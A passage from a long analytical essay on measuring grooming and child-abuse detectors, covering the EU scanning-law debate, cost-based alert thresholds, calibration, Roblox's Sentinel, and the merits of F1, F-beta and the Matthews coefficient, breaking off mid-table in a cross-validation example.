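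Supporters argue that scanning finds children whom nobody else would find. Detecting grooming in text is especially attractive because a service may be able to step in before the child sends any pictures. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern when the old law was about to lapse. In December 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, pressed the Irish government to conclude a permanent law "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

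The European Commission concluded that voluntary reporting contributes significantly to protecting children and that thousands were identified in the reporting period, but its figures support this less firmly than the wording suggests. Member states listed 22,473 children for 2024, but 19,344 were in Germany, whose statistics include cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counted only children identified from NCMEC reports and listed 6, in a year when it received 18,276 reports. Italy listed 135 grooming victims without saying how many cases began with a scan. The Commission replies that weighing a scanning law by the number of children rescued would be inappropriate, given what abuse does to each child. That is a fair objection to a simple tally, but we still need to know whether scanning found the children.

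Critics focus on the people scanned, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The data protection authorities were "particularly concerned" about searching private messages for grooming and unknown images, and the EDPB and EDPS thought the 2022 proposal left too much room for abuse. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* criticises the Commission's reasoning on proportionality. The Commission admitted that its data were insufficient for a definitive answer, then added that nothing indicated the law was disproportionate. Breyer, a longtime campaigner against scanning, calls this an argument from ignorance, and is right on that point because missing figures can't support either side.

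The German police figures from the months without a law can't show what happens when scanning stops. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June that the police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and that the lapse had changed nothing. But the average in 2024 was about 17,000 a month, so the number may have fallen substantially. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had also announced that they would go on scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

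Searching for grooming is still among the main disputes in the talks on a permanent law. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary call grooming a red line. The European Parliament wants searches approved in advance and limited to known images and specific users. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December 2026.

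Limiting searches to specific users would greatly increase precision if lawmakers applied it to grooming. Among a million users, 100 of them predators, the earlier detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate finds 90 predators and raises about 10,000 false alarms if it scans everyone. If user reports or police inquiries point to 500 users, 50 of them predators, scanning only those 500 finds 45 predators and raises four or five false alarms, but it cannot find the 50 predators outside that group.

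## Setting the alert threshold from costs and review capacity

A mistaken ban does far more harm than a mistaken entry in a moderator's queue, so the same score shouldn't trigger both. Decision theory supplies a rule for setting each threshold. Suppose a chat has probability p of being predatory, a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_miss. Flagging the chat has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

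p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to express them in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

For a moderator's queue, suppose a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%, so moderators should read any chat with more than a 1% chance of being predatory. For an automatic ban, suppose instead that a false alarm is 99 times worse than a miss. The threshold is then 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99%. Both thresholds apply to the least suspicious chat that the detector flags. Precision across all flagged chats will be higher, because most of them score above the threshold.

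The costs of false alarms and misses need the same baseline. Elkan criticises a published bank-loan data set whose cost table charged 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank ends up in the same position either way. The equivalent mistake in moderation is to count the reviewer's time on false alarms but not on correct alerts. If every review costs 1 and a missed grooming chat costs 100, a miss is 99 worse than a catch, because the caught chat also needs a review. The alert threshold is therefore a probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

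The harm from an error can also differ from one item to the next. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank should flag larger payments at a lower probability of fraud. A service could likewise set a lower threshold for chats in which two people seem to be arranging to meet.

### Scores that match real frequencies

The rule works only if p is a real probability. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 10% of the chats it scores at 0.10 are predatory. Training on balanced data breaks calibration, because the detector learns from a world in which half of all chats are predatory. Elkan proved a formula that corrects for this:

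corrected score = b′ × (p − p × b) ÷ (b − p × b + b′ × p − b × b′)

Here p is the detector's score, b is the prevalence in the training data and b′ is the real prevalence. The formula is easier to use with odds:

real odds = odds from the score × (real odds of a positive ÷ training odds of a positive)

The table gives the corrected probabilities for a detector that was well calibrated on balanced data.

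| Detector's score | Real prevalence 1% | Real prevalence 0.1% | Real prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a chat that scores 0.9 falls just below the 1% threshold for sending it to a moderator. An automatic ban would need a score of about 0.99999, and few detectors can reliably distinguish that from 0.999.

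Many classifiers flag an item when its score passes 0.5, which is the right threshold if both errors are equally bad. But after balanced training, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability equal to the prevalence. If one chat in 1,000 is predatory, a service that leaves the threshold at 0.5 therefore treats a miss as 999 times worse than a false alarm.

Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then choosing a threshold from the probabilities, since rebalancing made little difference to the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees of the time. Teams can still downsample to help a newer model learn if they correct the scores afterwards. The correction relies on the same assumption as converting precision to another prevalence, so it can't fix scores from a filtered data set such as PANC.

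Some detectors are badly calibrated even at the prevalence they trained on. Elkan says naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as independent evidence, usually ranks items correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to label chats at different scores and find the score at which the share of predatory chats reaches the cost threshold. In the invented stratified sample described earlier, 32 of the 4,000 labelled chats just below the detector's threshold were predatory, or 0.8%. If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the cost threshold is 1%, so those chats aren't quite worth reviewing. If a miss were 200 times worse, the cost threshold would be 0.5%, and the evaluator should lower the detector's threshold to include them.

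### Expected cost and net benefit

Once the costs are fixed, an evaluator can score a detector by what its errors cost:

expected cost per item = prevalence × (1 − recall) × C_miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × C_FA

Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, derived from the probability at which a patient would choose treatment. That probability reveals how the patient weighs an unnecessary treatment against a missed disease. With t as the cost threshold and N as the number of items,

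net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false alarms ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The factor t ÷ (1 − t) equals C_FA ÷ C_miss, so it converts false alarms into the equivalent number of missed chats. Net benefit equals prevalence minus (expected cost ÷ C_miss), so net benefit and expected cost always rank detectors the same way at a given cost ratio.

Two hypothetical detectors each check a million chats, 1,000 of which are predatory. The wide one finds 900 of these and raises 9,990 false alarms, while the narrow one finds 600 and raises 500. The table gives the total cost of each detector's errors over the million chats, with the less costly type of error set to 1.

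| Miss : false alarm | Cost threshold | Cost, wide | Cost, narrow | Cost, flag nothing | Net benefit, wide | Net benefit, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 | 1% | 19,890 | 40,100 | 99,000 | 799 | 595 |
| 9 : 1 | 10% | 10,890 | 4,100 | 9,000 | −210 | 544 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 10,090 | 900 | 1,000 | −9,090 | 100 |
| 1 : 99 | 99% | 989,110 | 49,900 | 1,000 | −988,110 | −48,900 |

In the top row, the wide detector's net benefit of 799 means it is worth as much as a detector that finds 799 predatory chats with no false alarms. In the second row, the wide detector does more harm than flagging nothing, and the narrow detector is clearly better. In the bottom row, neither detector should ban anyone automatically.

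Net benefit is positive only when precision is above the cost threshold. The wide detector's precision is 8.3%, so it is worth using at a threshold of 1% but not at 10%. When both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, which gives the earlier result that a detector beats flagging nothing on accuracy only if its precision exceeds 50%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object to accuracy because it assumes these equal costs. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers evaluating yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

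In Kaushik and Hasan's Roblox chat study, labelling every conversation safe was more accurate than all eight model results, but the comparison changes when errors are weighted by how bad they are. From the published figures, Phi-4 with examples becomes worth using when missing an unsafe conversation is about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and gpt-oss-120b with examples overtakes it at about 2.6. Above roughly 16, sending every conversation to a reviewer would be better than using any of the models. Reviewing everything did this well because 14.6% of the labelled conversations were unsafe. It would be far too expensive on a platform where one chat in 10,000 is predatory.

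An evaluator who labelled more high-scoring chats than low-scoring ones has to apply the sampling weights before computing net benefit, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains for medical studies that sample patients in a similar way. The maximum net benefit equals the prevalence, so a perfect classifier's score changes with the mix of cases, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises. Dividing net benefit by prevalence gives the share of the maximum achieved, which is 80% for the wide detector in the top row.

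### When nobody can agree on the costs

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed child and the harm of a false accusation, even though many people will object that nobody can put a price on either. Leaving that ratio unstated only makes it harder to challenge. Whoever runs the service may find it easier to say how many innocent chats a moderator should read to find one more predatory one. If they say 99, they have chosen a threshold of 1%.

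People will still disagree about the exchange rate, so the usual advice is to report results for a range of rates. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting net benefit across all exchange rates that seem reasonable, in a graph called a decision curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", and recommending a model if it has the highest benefit across the range. Drummond and Holte (2006) proposed cost curves, which plot expected cost instead.

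The narrow detector above is the better choice when a miss is between about 1 and 32 times as bad as a false alarm. The wide detector is better from about 32 to 9,900 times, and above that a service would do best to read every chat. A child-protection charity and a privacy group would probably never agree on an exact ratio, but to choose between these two detectors they only have to agree on whether it is above or below 32.

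Researchers disagree about whether to summarize performance across the range of cost ratios in a single number. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the detector's score and the true outcome (1 or 0), equals the expected cost averaged over every possible cost ratio. Critics object that many of those ratios are absurd. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and propose averaging only over a plausible interval of ratios.

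They tested the idea on models that predict breast cancer, where the recommended threshold for preventive treatment varies from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a worse Brier score than an untuned one, 0.0415 against 0.0263. But the tuned model scored better when the average covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. They average expected cost because they think an average of net benefit has no clear meaning when people value the outcomes differently. Both approaches assume calibrated scores, as does the derivation of net benefit in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025).

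An average is useful for comparing grooming detectors when one detector leads throughout the interval. When the lead changes partway, as it does at 32 in the invented example, the average depends on the endpoints the evaluator chose, and the whole table or curve is more useful to readers.

Some people would rather cap the harm to innocent users than trade it off against missed grooming, and then catch as much grooming as the cap allows. Chehbouni and colleagues did this with a 1% false-positive rate. A cap is easy to explain, but it still implies a cost ratio, and a cap expressed as a rate can allow many false alerts on a large platform.

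### A fixed number of reviews

The cost rule treats each chat separately, which assumes that a service can always review one more. Most moderation teams can read only a certain number of chats a day, k, so flagging one chat pushes another out of the queue. The best they can do is to review the k chats with the highest scores. Two measures fit this situation:

precision at k = positives among the top k ÷ k

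recall at k = positives among the top k ÷ all positives

In the stratified sample, the detector had flagged 10,000 of about 10 million chats, and an estimated 2,000 of those were among the 2,500 positives. Precision at 10,000 is therefore 20%, and recall at 10,000 is 80%. Even a perfect ranking could reach only 25% precision at 10,000, because there are only 2,500 positives. If the team could read only 1,000 chats, the best possible recall would be 40%. Evaluators should report these maximums beside the scores.

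Flores and colleagues show that precision at k, recall at k and net benefit always rank detectors in the same order when k and the data are fixed. All three then depend only on how many positives are in the top k. Calibration no longer matters, since only the order of the scores determines which messages are in the top k.

They add that measures of this kind assume more than k items are worth flagging. A team that doesn't check this assumption may read chats that aren't worth reading, or fail to notice that it needs more staff. Suppose the team in the example could also read the 50,000 chats just below the threshold. It would find about 400 more predatory chats and read 49,600 innocent ones, or 124 for each predatory one. Precision would fall to 4% and recall would rise to 96%. Whether to hire the extra moderators depends on whether a miss is more than 124 times as bad as a false alarm.

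A fixed k also works poorly when traffic changes. The team reads weak cases to fill its quota on quiet days and leaves strong ones unread on busy days. With a fixed threshold, the queue grows on busy days instead, and moderators may reach an alert too late to help the child. A service can track the score of the last chat its moderators reach and add staff when that score rises well above the cost threshold.

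### A wide filter followed by a strict check

A service can avoid some of this trade-off by running a high-recall filter that takes little compute, then a stricter check on the messages it flags. The system's recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates.

Suppose a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks a million chats, 1,000 of them predatory. It passes on 950 predatory chats and 49,950 innocent ones, a precision of 1.9%. A second stage with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on these chats flags 855 predatory chats and 999 innocent ones, so precision rises to 46% and overall recall is 85.5%. The second stage, which may be a slow language model or a person, reads only about 5% of the chats.

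The evaluator has to measure the second stage's error rates on chats that passed the first. The innocent chats among them look the most like grooming, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low. Later stages cannot recover a chat that the first stage dropped.

The threshold at each stage depends on the consequences of errors there. A false alarm from the filter uses some computing or takes a few minutes of a moderator's time, so a threshold of 1% may be reasonable. The final decision to ban someone needs a probability closer to 99%, and most of that certainty has to come from evidence gathered after the filter.

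### Roblox's Sentinel

Sentinel, which Roblox has run since late 2024, is a first stage of this kind. The documentation released with its code, Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), describes it as a "high-recall candidate generator" that accepts some false alarms to miss less. The second-stage analysts are typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts.

Sentinel converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with two indexes of examples. One contains ordinary chat from users with long, clean records, and the other contains 13,000 snippets from conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. A message scores higher the closer it is to the harmful examples relative to the ordinary ones, and Sentinel ignores messages that aren't close to either. The harmful examples are the "negative index" in Roblox's announcement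 but "positive examples" in the code's documentation, so anyone testing the software should check which examples each label refers to.

Sentinel then combines a user's recent scores by their skewness:

skewness = average of (score − mean)³ ÷ (standard deviation)³

If 95 of a user's 100 messages score 0 and five score 1, the mean score is only 0.05 but the skewness is 4.1. A user with 1,000 messages, 50 of which score 1, has the same skewness but ten times as many risky messages.

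Sentinel's score is useful for ranking users, but it isn't a probability, so a platform can't compare it directly with a 1% cost threshold. The platform first has to label some of its own users' chats and measure how often scores in each range correspond to real cases. The second version, from August 2026, makes this easier because it includes a tool for tuning Sentinel on a platform's own labelled data, according to ROOST, the open-source safety group that now hosts the software.

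Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models* reports that, in one test, this tool tried 324 configurations in under three minutes. The best one raised ROC-AUC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, from 0.894 to 0.996. The 0.996 is probably too high if the same data was used both to choose the best configuration and to score it. ROC-AUC also isn't tied to a particular threshold, so it can't show how many false alarms analysts would face.

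Roblox says Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports of potential child exploitation to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, or six to seven a day. It also credits Sentinel's early detection with 35% of the cases detected in that period and nearly 70% in the year to 7 August 2026. Both percentages leave out cases that nobody detected, so neither measures recall. The share could have risen because Sentinel improved, because Roblox used it more widely, or because other methods found fewer cases.

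It is also unclear what counts as a case. If 1,200 reports were 35% of the total, Roblox would have found only about 3,400 cases in six months. But it made more than 65,000 reports to NCMEC in all of 2025, so the percentages probably refer to a narrower group of cases.

Roblox has not published Sentinel's recall, precision, false-positive rate or threshold, or the number of flags its analysts reviewed. If they reviewed 12,000 flags to produce the 1,200 reports, about 10% of flags led to a report. If they reviewed 120,000, about 1% did. Either rate could be reasonable for a filter that feeds human investigators, but the lower one would require far more analysts and expose far more innocent users to scrutiny.

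The company has been more open about voice chat. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports a recall of 61% at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged across languages and weighted by each language's use on the platform. Readers can use these two figures to estimate how many flags would be correct. If 1% of voice clips broke the rules, for example, about 38% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

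Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also lists 3,130,004 appeals by EU users in 2025. Roblox fully reversed its decision in 390,857 of them, or 12.5%. The appeals cover all types of violations and detection methods, so the figures can't be used to estimate Sentinel's errors.

In its 2026 reply to Ofcom, Roblox blacked out technical details that offenders could use to get around its controls. The risk of evasion is a good reason to keep the threshold and the examples secret, but a weaker reason to withhold how many flags analysts reviewed and how many they confirmed. Those two counts would give Sentinel's precision without revealing how it scores a message.

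## Choosing a summary score: F1, weighted F-scores and the Matthews coefficient

A service that has agreed how bad each kind of error is can rank its detectors by expected cost alone. Most published work sets no costs and instead reports one summary score, usually F1. Every such score still implies a judgement about how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm, although few papers state it.

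### F1 when positives are rare

In counts, F1 is

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false alarms + misses)

F1 does not count true negatives. The hypothetical detector with 80 true positives, 120 false alarms and 20 misses has an F1 of 160 ÷ 300, or 0.53, whether it correctly ignored 9,780 innocent conversations or 9.78 million. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) gives search engines as a case where this is useful, because ignoring a huge number of irrelevant documents should not raise the score. The same reasoning applies to innocent chat.

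*An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) converts F1 into a quantity that is easier to interpret, called F*. It equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which is the same as true positives ÷ (true positives + false alarms + misses). For the invented detector, F* is 80 ÷ 220, so 36% of the conversations that were predatory or flagged were both. F* always ranks detectors in the same order as F1.

Although F1 doesn't include true negatives, it falls as prevalence falls, because precision does. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) includes a proof of this. The table shows the effect for a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and for a rule that flags every item.

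| Prevalence | Precision | F1 of the detector | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence therefore can't be compared. BERT-base had similar false-positive rates in the two tests on PANC's innocent segments described earlier, but the published precision and recall give an F1 of 0.88 in the first and 0.35 in the second, which had far fewer positives.

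The last column matters most when positives are common. Flagging everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, so its F1 is 2 × prevalence ÷ (1 + prevalence). On the labelled Roblox conversations, 14.6% of which were unsafe, that gives an F1 of 0.25. Two of the eight model results there had an F1 of 0.28, so they were hardly better than sending every conversation to a reviewer. On a balanced test set, flagging everything scores 0.67, so a detector with an F1 of 0.70 is only slightly better.

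Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the measure unsuitable for most contexts. That is too harsh for grooming detection, where a reader usually wants a score that leaves out the true negatives, as F1 does. The more serious problem is that F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, whether or not that suits the detector's use.

### Macro F1 and other averages over classes

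Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the predatory and innocent classes. For the innocent class, true negatives take the place of true positives. Half of the score therefore comes from the innocent class, which is easy to classify. Opitz found that researchers nevertheless often justify macro F1 by saying that their classes are imbalanced.

The invented detector has an F1 of 0.53 on predatory conversations and 0.99 on innocent ones, so its macro F1 is 0.76. A rule that flags nothing scores 0 and 0.995, so its macro F1 is 0.50. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a macro F1 of 0.57, although only one in 12 of its alerts is correct.

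Some papers use the name "macro F1" for a different formula, the harmonic mean of precision and recall after each has been averaged over the classes. Opitz cites a proof that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. For the detector at 0.1% prevalence, the second formula gives 0.69 instead of 0.57, and both scores are far above the F1 of 0.15 on the predatory class.

Micro F1 and weighted F1 are even less suitable. Micro F1 equals accuracy when it pools both classes. Weighted F1 weights each class's F1 by its prevalence, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.985 when 1% of conversations are predatory. It can also fall when a detector gets an additional conversation right. If one more predatory conversation were added to the test set and the invented detector flagged it, weighted F1 would drop from 0.98830 to 0.98828, because the predatory class, which has the lower F1, would get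 slightly more weight.

### F-beta: weighting misses against false alarms

F-beta lets the evaluator choose the balance between the two errors:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives ÷ [(1 + β²) × true positives + β² × misses + false alarms]

In the weighted F-score Fβ, one miss counts as much as β² false alarms, and β = 1 gives F1. A miss counts as much as four false alarms in F2 and nine in F3, while in F0.5 a false alarm counts as much as four misses. *Selecting a classification performance measure* describes the weight as something to set from outside considerations, so an evaluator should choose β before seeing the results.

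β² is not the same as the ratio from the previous section, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, because finding one more predatory chat both removes a miss and adds a true positive to the numerator. The two can therefore rank detectors differently. Suppose a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The hypothetical wide detector finds 900 of 1,000 predatory chats with 9,990 false alarms, so its errors are as bad as 12,490 false alarms. The narrow one finds 600 with 500 false alarms, so its errors are as bad as 10,500 false alarms, which makes it the better detector. But F5, in which β² is 25, ranks the wide detector higher, at 0.65 against 0.60.

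The wide detector has the lower expected cost once a miss is more than 32 times as bad as a false alarm, but it has the higher F-beta score once β² exceeds about 18. An evaluator who knows the cost ratio should therefore calculate expected cost directly.

### How the weights decided the PAN 2012 rankings

PAN ranked teams by F0.5 for identifying predators and by F3 for picking out their suspicious lines. Giacomo Inches, one of the organisers, gives the reasons in his doctoral thesis (Inches, 2015, *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Short User-Generated Documents*). A police officer has limited time and should spend it on the right suspects, which favours precision. Once the officer has a suspect, seeing more of the relevant lines makes finding good evidence more likely, which favours recall.

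The table compares three entries in the first task, which had 254 predators to find. The F2 column is calculated from the published counts and was not used in the competition.

| Team | Users flagged | Predators found | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esaú Villatoro-Tello's team (1st) | 204 | 200 | 98% | 79% | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.820 |
| Gunnar Eriksson and Jussi Karlgren (5th) | 265 | 227 | 86% | 89% | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.886 |
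| Peersman and colleagues (6th) | 170 | 152 | 89% | 60% | 0.814 | 0.717 | 0.641 |

Changing β moves the score of Peersman and colleagues' system from 0.64 to 0.81, even though what it flagged stays the same. An F0.5 of 0.81 in one paper could easily look better than an F1 of 0.75 in another, although the first system may be worse.

The choice of weights also decided the winner. Inches writes that first and fifth place swap if F1 replaces F0.5, but by his published scores, Eriksson and Karlgren would move from fifth to first and the four teams above them would each drop one place. Their system found 27 more predators than the F0.5 winner's and raised 34 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a predator is more than about 1.3 times as bad as checking an innocent user. Most police forces would surely judge a miss to be worse than that, provided an officer checks each name before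 anyone acts on it.

Some participants objected similarly at the time and proposed a β of at least 2. Peersman and colleagues wanted to reverse both weights. They thought the first task should shorten the list of users to check while keeping nearly all the predators on it, and that an officer reading a suspect's messages needs to see the most striking ones first. For the first task, they preferred their first-stage detector to their finished system because it missed fewer predators.

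The finished system scores higher than the first stage even on F3, 0.86 to 0.81 on the validation data. The first stage scores higher only when β is above about 3.9. It found five more predators but raised 90 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be a reasonable view, but it requires weighting recall more heavily than any of the participants seems to have proposed.

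In the second task, F3 rewarded an entry that returned a very large number of lines. The four entries below show the range.

| Team | Lines returned | Relevant lines | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and Grozea (1st) | 63,290 | 5,790 | 9% | 89% | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| April Kontostathis's team (2nd) | 19,535 | 3,249 | 17% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Peersman and colleagues (3rd) | 4,717 | 1,688 | 36% | 26% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
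| Colin Morris and Graeme Hirst (5th) | 2,685 | 1,211 | 45% | 19% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The winners, Popescu and Grozea (2012, *Kernel methods and string kernels for authorship analysis*), would have come fifth on F1. Inches describes an entry that returned every line by every user it had identified as a predator. This entry was almost certainly theirs, since he describes its method as working on sequences of characters, as theirs did. An officer using it would read about 11 lines for each relevant one, compared with about three using the system of Peersman and colleagues.

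Together, the teams submitted 113,888 different lines, of which the organisers judged 6,478 relevant. An entry that returned all of them would have had a precision of 6% and an F3 of 0.38, enough for third place. An evaluation with a β as high as 3 therefore needs to limit how much the detector may flag, or at least include the score for flagging everything as a comparison.

The line results are also less certain than the predator results, because a single expert judged the lines and reviewed only those that at least one team had submitted. Relevant lines that every team overlooked therefore do not count as misses.

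### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews coefficient, often shortened to MCC, uses all four outcomes. Write a 1 for each predatory item and a 0 for each innocent one, and in a second column a 1 for each flagged item and a 0 for each unflagged one. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. With TP, TN, FP and FN for true positives, true negatives, false alarms and misses,

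MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

It runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, through 0, the expected value for guessing, to 1, when every answer is right. For the invented detector,

MCC = (80 × 9,780 − 120 × 20) ÷ √(200 × 100 × 9,900 × 9,800) = 780,000 ÷ 1,392,982 = 0.56

In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the MCC over both F1 and accuracy. They argue that the MCC is high only if a detector does well on both positives and negatives, and it doesn't change if the names of the two classes are swapped. The formula gives 0 ÷ 0 for a detector that flags nothing, and they show that the sensible value in that case is 0.

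*Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) gives an example in which F1 is 0.5 both for a classifier that does no better than chance and for one that has real skill. The Matthews coefficient is 0 for the first and about 0.44 for the second. These scores would result, for example, from 25 items in each of the four cells in the first case, and from 5 true positives, 5 misses, 5 false alarms and 85 true negatives in the second. Precision is 50% in both cases, which random guessing would be expected to achieve when half of the items are positive, but not when only a tenth are.

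This advantage mostly disappears when positives are very rare. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the result in the title for a growing number of true negatives. The reason is easier to see from another way of writing the coefficient. When it is positive, it equals the square root of two differences multiplied together:

- recall minus the false-positive rate, which is Peirce's score for the tornado forecasts
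- precision minus the share of unflagged items that are positive

For a usable grooming detector, both subtracted terms are tiny, so the Matthews coefficient is approximately the square root of precision × recall. The next table uses the same detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Prevalence | Matthews coefficient | √(precision × recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
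| 1% | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0.623 |
| 0.1% | 0.271 | 0.273 | 0.151 |
| 0.01% | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.018 |

Crall notes that ecologists knew this result under other names. They did not want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change because someone had added sites in swamps and cities, where neither flower grows. Similarly, adding a million homework chats to a grooming test should barely change the score if the detector flags none of them. The number of true negatives created by cutting chats into smaller pieces also matters little.

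The coefficient also falls as prevalence falls, though less steeply than F1. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that the combinations of recall and false-positive rate that give the same Matthews score change with prevalence, so the ranking of two detectors can change too. At 10% prevalence, the wide detector above scores 0.89 and the narrow one 0.75, but at 1% the wide one scores 0.65 and the narrow one 0.74. Their F1 ranking also reverses. Evaluators should therefore adjust the number of false alarms to the platform's prevalence before calculating either score.

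Opitz objects that the Matthews coefficient can fall when a classifier gets one more item right. That can happen only with three or more classes, so it is no reason to avoid the coefficient for a two-class task like this one. A bigger drawback is that the coefficient has no adjustable weight for balancing precision against recall. In the PAN competition, it would have ranked Villatoro-Tello's team ahead of Eriksson and Karlgren, 0.878 to 0.875, while F1 ranked them behind, 0.873 to 0.875. These differences are too small to show which system is better, and neither score reflects the harm of missing a predator.

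### What happens when a team tunes a detector to a score

A summary score has more influence when a team also uses it to set the threshold. F-beta can be written as

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives ÷ (β² × positives + flagged items)

Flagging one more item with probability p of being predatory adds, on average, (1 + β²) × p to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator. The score rises only if (1 + β²) × p is greater than the current score. The best probability threshold is therefore the highest achievable score divided by 1 + β², which is half the highest achievable score for F1.

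If a detector's best F1 is 0.62, tuning for F1 means flagging items with a probability above 31%, which treats a miss as 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If its best F1 is 0.20, the threshold is 10% and a miss is treated as 9 times as bad. This ratio depends on how good the detector is and how rare grooming is, not on the harm to a child or an innocent user. The moderator's queue in the earlier example needed a threshold of 1%, which tuning for F1 would give only if the detector's best F1 were 0.02.

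Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated the consequences. They drew items from two overlapping groups and made the positive group rarer without otherwise changing either group. At each prevalence, they chose the threshold that maximized each score. The table shows the resulting recall.

| Prevalence | Tuned for F1.5 | Tuned for the Matthews coefficient | Tuned for F0.5 | Tuned for their robust Matthews coefficient |
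|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.1% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 80.7% |
| 5% | 61.2% | 51.3% | 31.9% | 67.8% |
| 1% | 42.9% | 31.5% | 18.3% | 70.4% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the threshold with the best Matthews score missed more than two thirds of the positives. Holzmann and Klar conclude that the usual scores favour classifiers that ignore the rare class, and they propose modified versions with a setting that limits how far recall can fall.

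The robust versions gain recall by giving up precision. At 1% prevalence, the published rates imply a precision of about 35% with the ordinary Matthews coefficient and about 9% with the robust one in the table. Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. If the cost ratio stays fixed, a detector should catch a smaller share of positives as they become rarer, because each extra catch brings more false alarms. The robust versions suit a service that is willing to read more innocent chats per predator as predators become rarer. Such a service could also make that preference explicit by choosing a higher cost ratio.

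### Averaging F1 over folds

Small data sets raise a further problem when the evaluator uses cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. Averaging accuracy over folds of equal size gives the same result as calculating it once from all the errors, but this is not true of F1.

In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz give a real example from a text-classification task with 1,504 items, only 15 of them positive, split into four folds.

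| Fold | Positives | True positives | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

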